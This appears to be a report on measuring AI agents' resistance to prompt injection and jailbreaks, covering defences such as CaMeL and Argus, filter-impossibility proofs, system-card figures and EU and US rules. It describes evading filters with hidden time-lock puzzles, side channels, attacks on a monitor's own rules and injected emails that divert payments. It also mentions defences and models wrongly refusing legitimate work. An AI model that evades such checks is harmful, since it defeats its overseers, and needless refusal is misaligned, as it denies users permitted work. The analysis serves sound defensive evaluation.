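Side channels reveal information through a system's behaviour rather than its messages. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two that work against CaMeL. In one, the number of times a program contacts a website depends on a private value, so the site's owner can work out the value by counting visits. In the other, an attacker makes the program stop with an error only if a secret has a particular value, then learns whether it does by checking if the next step happened.

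The loss of usefulness may also be greater than AgentDojo suggests. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks where they discover the necessary steps as they work. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half of these tasks under attack, roughly its score on AgentDojo. Every defence added to the agent sharply reduced the share of tasks it completed, although most had kept it above 50 percent on AgentDojo. Attacks very rarely succeeded against the defended agents, but this was partly because the defences blocked legitimate work. Asking the user whenever a policy is unclear restores some of that work, but a user who sees too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

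### A defence supported only by tests

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) presents a different approach, called Argus. Argus attaches to an existing agent without changing the agent's code and watches the agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a website.

Argus derives a list of permitted files and websites from the user's request. It pauses any other operation that could send data out or change files outside the agent's workspace. It then decides simple cases with fixed rules and uses a language model to judge the rest. If Argus rejects an operation, it stops only the process that attempted it, so the agent can try another way to do its task.

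The team tested it with a benchmark they had built themselves, running each attack five times and counting it as successful if it worked even once:

| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

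These rates cover 111 attacks. The paper gives 38.9 percent for GPT-5.1 with Argus, but that figure also includes 15 attacks that tried to shut Argus down, which the other rates leave out. All 15 failed against GPT-5.1.

The agents completed nearly as many tasks with Argus as without it, which is an advantage over the stricter designs. But only six attacks targeted Argus's own authorisation rules. Three of the six succeeded with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2, no fewer than without Argus. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but they give no sign that Argus helps those models against an attacker who knows how it works. There is also no proof of robustness when a language model makes the final decision.

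Kashyap and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same benchmark with GPT-5.1. It stopped 54.8 percent of all 126 attacks and completed 77.0 percent of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1 percent and completed 98.2 percent. CaMeL's failures don't necessarily contradict its guarantee, which covers only its own threat model and depends on its policies. In 15 of the attacks, the malicious instruction was in the user's request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but that can explain at most 15 of its 57 failures. The others may come from loose policies or from corrupted values. Good policies are hard to write for an agent that works through shell commands, since one command can do almost anything.

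### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting manipulated inputs and classifying them correctly are closely linked problems. Detection sounds much easier because a filter can reject a manipulated input without having to interpret it correctly.

Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε of it. The detector can then serve as the basis for a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

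1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be right. The same reasoning works for any measure of distance, such as the number of changed words in an email.

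Tramèr uses this method to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. It isn't a practical way to build a classifier, because the search in step 2 would usually take far too long, and it doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. A detector with 90 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a slow classifier with 90 percent at 4/255, when the best known result without extra training data was about 79 percent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Extra computing time might conceivably explain the difference, but nobody knew how to use it to improve robustness, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

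### An impossibility result for filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

An innocent prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording. The attacker makes those choices so that they encode a puzzle with a harmful request inside, while the prompt still looks ordinary. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to detect the request.

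The result depends on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof.
- The filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a company with an equally powerful filter that it trusted could use that in place of the model.
- There are many possible innocent prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
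- The model is one that decodes and solves such puzzles. The team constructed it for the proof and concedes that its behaviour may be contrived.

The last assumption most limits what the theorem means in practice. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but a filter might still work well for a particular one. A second version also rules out filters slower than the model, but it assumes that the model shares a secret key with the attacker, which fits a model with a deliberate backdoor better than an ordinary one.

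Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They prove a similar result for filters that check a model's output, even ones that use more computing time than the model, but only where the harm is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

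## What do developers report, and what must they show?

Most companies that build on a commercial model never attack it themselves. They rely on its system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's tests and safeguards. System cards go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within eleven weeks it had published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

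### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes five main robustness tests:

| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks | Models told to jailbreak GPT models | A fixed set of prompts | No | Off | Refused 91.5–98.3%, depending on the topic |
| Jailbreaks over several messages | Attackers kept out of training | Several budgets; one success breaks the model | Yes | Off | Better than earlier models, shown as a curve |
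| Direct prompt injection | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Not stated | Not stated | Resisted 99.99% |
| Indirect prompt injection | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | Not stated | Resisted 99.79% |
| Indirect prompt injection, run with Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks selected from public contests | Up to 15 per scenario | No | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

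A test run with safeguards off measures only the model's own refusals. In production, separate classifiers also screen conversations and may block a jailbreak that gets past the model.

The fixed jailbreak test makes progress look faster than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of the high-risk biology prompts and Astra refused 97.3 percent. But the attacking models wrote those prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI notes this and says the older models' scores don't represent ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That makes Astra's high score better evidence than a high score on familiar attacks alone, though separate scores for the two halves would be more informative.

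The cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did worse than Astra. On the same five topics, Sol refused between 79.8 and 90.5 percent of the prompts, and Luna between 73.0 and 89.3 percent. Luna refused more cybersecurity prompts than Sol, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well. A company can't assume that a smaller model is as robust as the flagship model in the same family.

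OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards running. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours on the tested model, not counting the computing used by the attackers. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't see. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies, which had less access, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to get the model to do more of what the policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated its severity by how capable the model remained. The companies may therefore have found lesser jailbreaks.

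### What 99.99 and 97.13 percent measure

On October 7, OpenAI published an update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent against direct injections and 97.13 percent against indirect ones. The direct injection test concerns the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The indirect injection test is closer to what a dishonest supplier would do to the accounts assistant.

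The September card defines such scores as the defender's success rate "averaged per defender query". If the October scores use the same definition, GPT-6 Sol failed against about one direct attack query in 10,000 and one indirect attack query in 35. The failure rate for indirect attacks is then nearly 300 times the rate for direct ones, although the two scores look similar. That factor is rough, because the direct attack score of 99.99 percent could be rounded from anything between 99.985 and 99.995.

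Neither figure is the probability that someone will breach a workflow built on GPT-6 Sol. Every query in the test is an attack, but the chance of a breach also depends on how many attacks a workflow receives. An attacker who can send 100 emails has 100 chances. The rest of the workflow matters too, since a payment tool that pays only accounts on file can stop a theft even after an injection changes the model's output. Conversely, an injection could get a false invoice paid without the model breaking any rule that the test checks.

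Test results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI trained the GPT-6 models against the same kind of automated attacker, GPT-Red, that it used to test them. The results may not hold against a criminal who uses a technique that GPT-Red rarely tries.

A per-query average can also hide a weak scenario. Suppose a tester gives an attacker up to 50 tries in each of ten scenarios and moves on after a success. The model resists all 50 tries in nine scenarios but fails on the first try in the tenth. It has resisted 450 of 451 queries, or 99.8 percent, but the attacker succeeded in one of the ten scenarios. OpenAI may have run its test differently, but readers need the number of scenarios and the number of queries in each to rule this out.

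OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because its tests, graders and policies change. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added injection results to the GPT-5.6 card in August. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.23 percent against indirect attacks and GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent, which would be a small improvement if the scores were comparable. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, so later models can't be compared with earlier ones on those tests.

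### Three tests of the same two models

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra took at least three tests of indirect injection. Two are in the Astra card. The third is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark made by a security vendor that shares its name with the detector tested on poisoned agent memory. These are the attack success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
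| GPT-Red, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |
| FrontierBreach | 33.3% | 7.6% | 4-fold |

Astra does better on all three tests, which is good evidence that it is more resistant to injections. The improvement is far larger on GPT-Red's attacks, the kind OpenAI trained against, than on the two collections from elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if some of Astra's training taught it to handle GPT-Red in particular.

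Other differences could contribute. The Gray Swan figures measure how often at least one of 15 attempts worked, so they can't be compared directly with an average per query. OpenAI also says the version of Astra in that test had its safeguards enabled, but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol did. For someone deciding whether to deploy Astra, 8.5 percent is still a more useful warning than 0.21 percent, because it accounts for an attacker who tries again.

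### An agent with no recorded failures

In late September OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on Astra and can handle a user's email, calendar and purchases. A dot may read thousands of messages from strangers, so OpenAI tested it with simulated inboxes. Each inbox held 500 emails, including 166 that GPT-Red wrote to get the agent to reveal information, forward mail or divert a payment. GPT-Red had information about the available tools and the policy on when a dot must ask its user for approval. In 100 runs, none of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded.

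An agent may be more cautious when a third of the mail in its inbox is hostile. In a second test, GPT-Red therefore worked on one email at a time, revising it after each failure, and each version went to an agent that had not seen the earlier ones. None of its 2,638 attempts, made in 100 separate chains, succeeded.

These are strong results, particularly the second, because the attacker adapted. But they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would be, because emails in the same inbox share one agent and attempts in the same chain share one goal. If each inbox counts as a single trial, 100 runs without a successful attack are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent per inbox.

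Human testers, some posing as colleagues, online shops or other agents, did find weaknesses. Dots generally resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments but had problems with how they disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed those problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched the product while still working on known vulnerabilities, arguing that they were often hard to reproduce and usually required elaborate preparation and either a very permissive user request or advanced techniques. A buyer who saw only the automated results would not know about these vulnerabilities.

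### What went wrong with GPT-6.2

OpenAI's next flagship was less robust in at least one respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the November card, lists among OpenAI's own highlights that the company changed when both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

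SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, had found a related failure, which it describes in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received several versions of the same model with different protections, so it could test the protections separately. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra had behaved better under similar conditions. The versions with full production safeguards refused those requests throughout.

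SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied new versions on November 6, and the updated model refused every request in that test even with the classifiers off. The public release came on November 17. A test of the complete system would have missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked what the earlier model failed to refuse. An attacker who later found a way around the classifiers would have had a model that refused almost nothing.

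Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate work. In SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI includes in the September card, the protected system refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from about 1 percent. For a biology laboratory, the increase in blocked harmless requests may matter more than the improvement in refusing harmful ones.

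### Why figures from different developers can't be ranked

Anthropic's early 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much one model's score can vary. In a coding environment, no injection succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded about 18 percent of the time without safeguards. When the attacker had up to 200 attempts, it succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time without safeguards and more than half the time with them.

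That 80 percent can't be meaningfully compared with Astra's 0.21 percent, and neither can Opus 4.6's zero in the coding environment, because the tests differ in the agent's job, the attacker, the number of attempts and the unit that the percentage counts. The first comparison would make Anthropic's model look hundreds of times easier to hijack, and the second would make it look safer.

A harder test can make a careful developer look worse. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models in the late-2025 red-teaming competition. Anthropic's high figures for screen-based agents may therefore reflect the attackers' persistence and the task's difficulty more than Claude's position relative to its competitors. If customers rank developers by these figures anyway, developers have a commercial reason to publish results from easier tests.

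Giving every model the same prompts would solve only part of the problem, because attacks are often much less effective against models from a different developer. OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks were built to beat GPT models, so Claude or Gemini might resist them and still be easy to break with prompts developed against that model. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, the same definition of success and equal effort spent adapting attacks to each model. Evaluators must also report whether the products' normal safeguards were on, since a developer may put most of its protection outside the model.

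### Tests by outsiders

The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed comes closer to a fair comparison, because participants attacked all 13 models in the same scenarios under the same rules. But it was only partly independent of the companies whose models it tested. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the analysis, along with staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, later helped OpenAI test Astra. The models were from 2025, so the ranking can't show which current model is safest.

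Two academic benchmarks, ANGLER and COPEX, test newer models, and most of their attack success rates are much higher than the failure rates in OpenAI's card. They include routes into the system that GPT-Red's injections don't cover, some of which are outside the model's control.

PromptArmor has tested more of the latest models. It starts with realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on ones that its researchers have found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. These are some of the results, with PromptArmor's 95 percent margins of error:

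| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The percentages all fit 210 results per model, which could be 42 cases run five times each. With 210 results each, Astra would have failed 16 times and Fable 5.2 21 times, too small a difference to rank them. Judging by the margins of error, the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably too large to be due to chance. But if the 210 results come from only 42 cases, the real margins are wider, because runs of the same case tend to have the same outcome.

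PromptArmor advertises the benchmark partly on its high success rates against leading models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need protection. This is a reason to want an academic or government team to repeat the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, so the rates may differ at other settings. One version of Grok failed nearly three times as often as the other, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how robust a model is.

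### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires robustness from systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness. The accounts assistant probably falls outside this class, because the Act doesn't list paying a company's invoices as a high-risk use. The Act also exempts tools for detecting financial fraud from its credit-scoring category.

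Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifetime. It uses "robustness" mainly for resistance to errors and faults, and deals with deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, a system needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these kinds of attack:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
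- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model

Prompt injection isn't on the list by name, but the article still seems to cover indirect injection, because it separately requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The article covers jailbreaks less clearly, because the attacker may be an authorised user.

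Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate, a minimum robust accuracy or a number of attempts that a system must survive. What counts as appropriate depends on the circumstances and the risks, so a recruitment system that fails against one attack in 100 isn't automatically legal or illegal. The article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

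The developer of a high-risk system must document its tests and state in its instructions what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity customers can expect. For most of the listed uses, the developer can assess its own compliance without an outside laboratory. The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-6 Sol has to show that the whole tool is secure. OpenAI's 97.13 percent figure can be only a small part of that evidence.

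These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until the earlier date, a European company can deploy a recruitment agent without meeting Article 15, though data protection and other laws still apply.

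The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. This requirement also has no pass mark, and a test for catastrophic misuse may reveal little about whether an agent will pay a false invoice.

### Standards and voluntary guidance

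Technical standards are supposed to make Article 15 specific enough to apply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, with one planned standard on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity. Once the EU officially lists a standard, systems that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The work fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement.

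A standard could specify how to test, including which attackers to include, how many attempts they get, what they know and how long they may adapt. Each industry could then set limits that suit its own risks. This would be more useful than setting only a maximum attack success rate, which developers could easily meet by testing with weak attacks. If the standard also fixed the attacks, developers could train against them.

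Some international standards cover related topics, but not how well an agent resists attacks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, an approach that suits classifiers better than agents. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification shows that a company has procedures for handling risks, but not how often its agent obeys a planted instruction.

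In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires compliance. Under its risk management framework, organisations should evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems, but they decide how much risk to accept. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests red-teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction, among other attacks. The supplement is more specific about language models than Article 15, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

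### Outside audits in the United States

The US developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement implements voluntary commitments signed at the White House in September.

It isn't yet clear whether these audits will cover adversarial robustness. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A developer could pass an audit of controls with a model that is easy to hijack, because the audit might check only that the developer has a red team, that the team reports to someone who can delay a release, and that staff follow up its findings.

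To audit robustness, auditors would need to attack the product themselves, or at least choose some of the attacks and inspect the raw results, including failed attempts and changes to the scoring. They would also need access to versions with individual safeguards switched off, as SecureBio had. SecureBio's test took less than three weeks from first access to final report and led OpenAI to repair the model before release.
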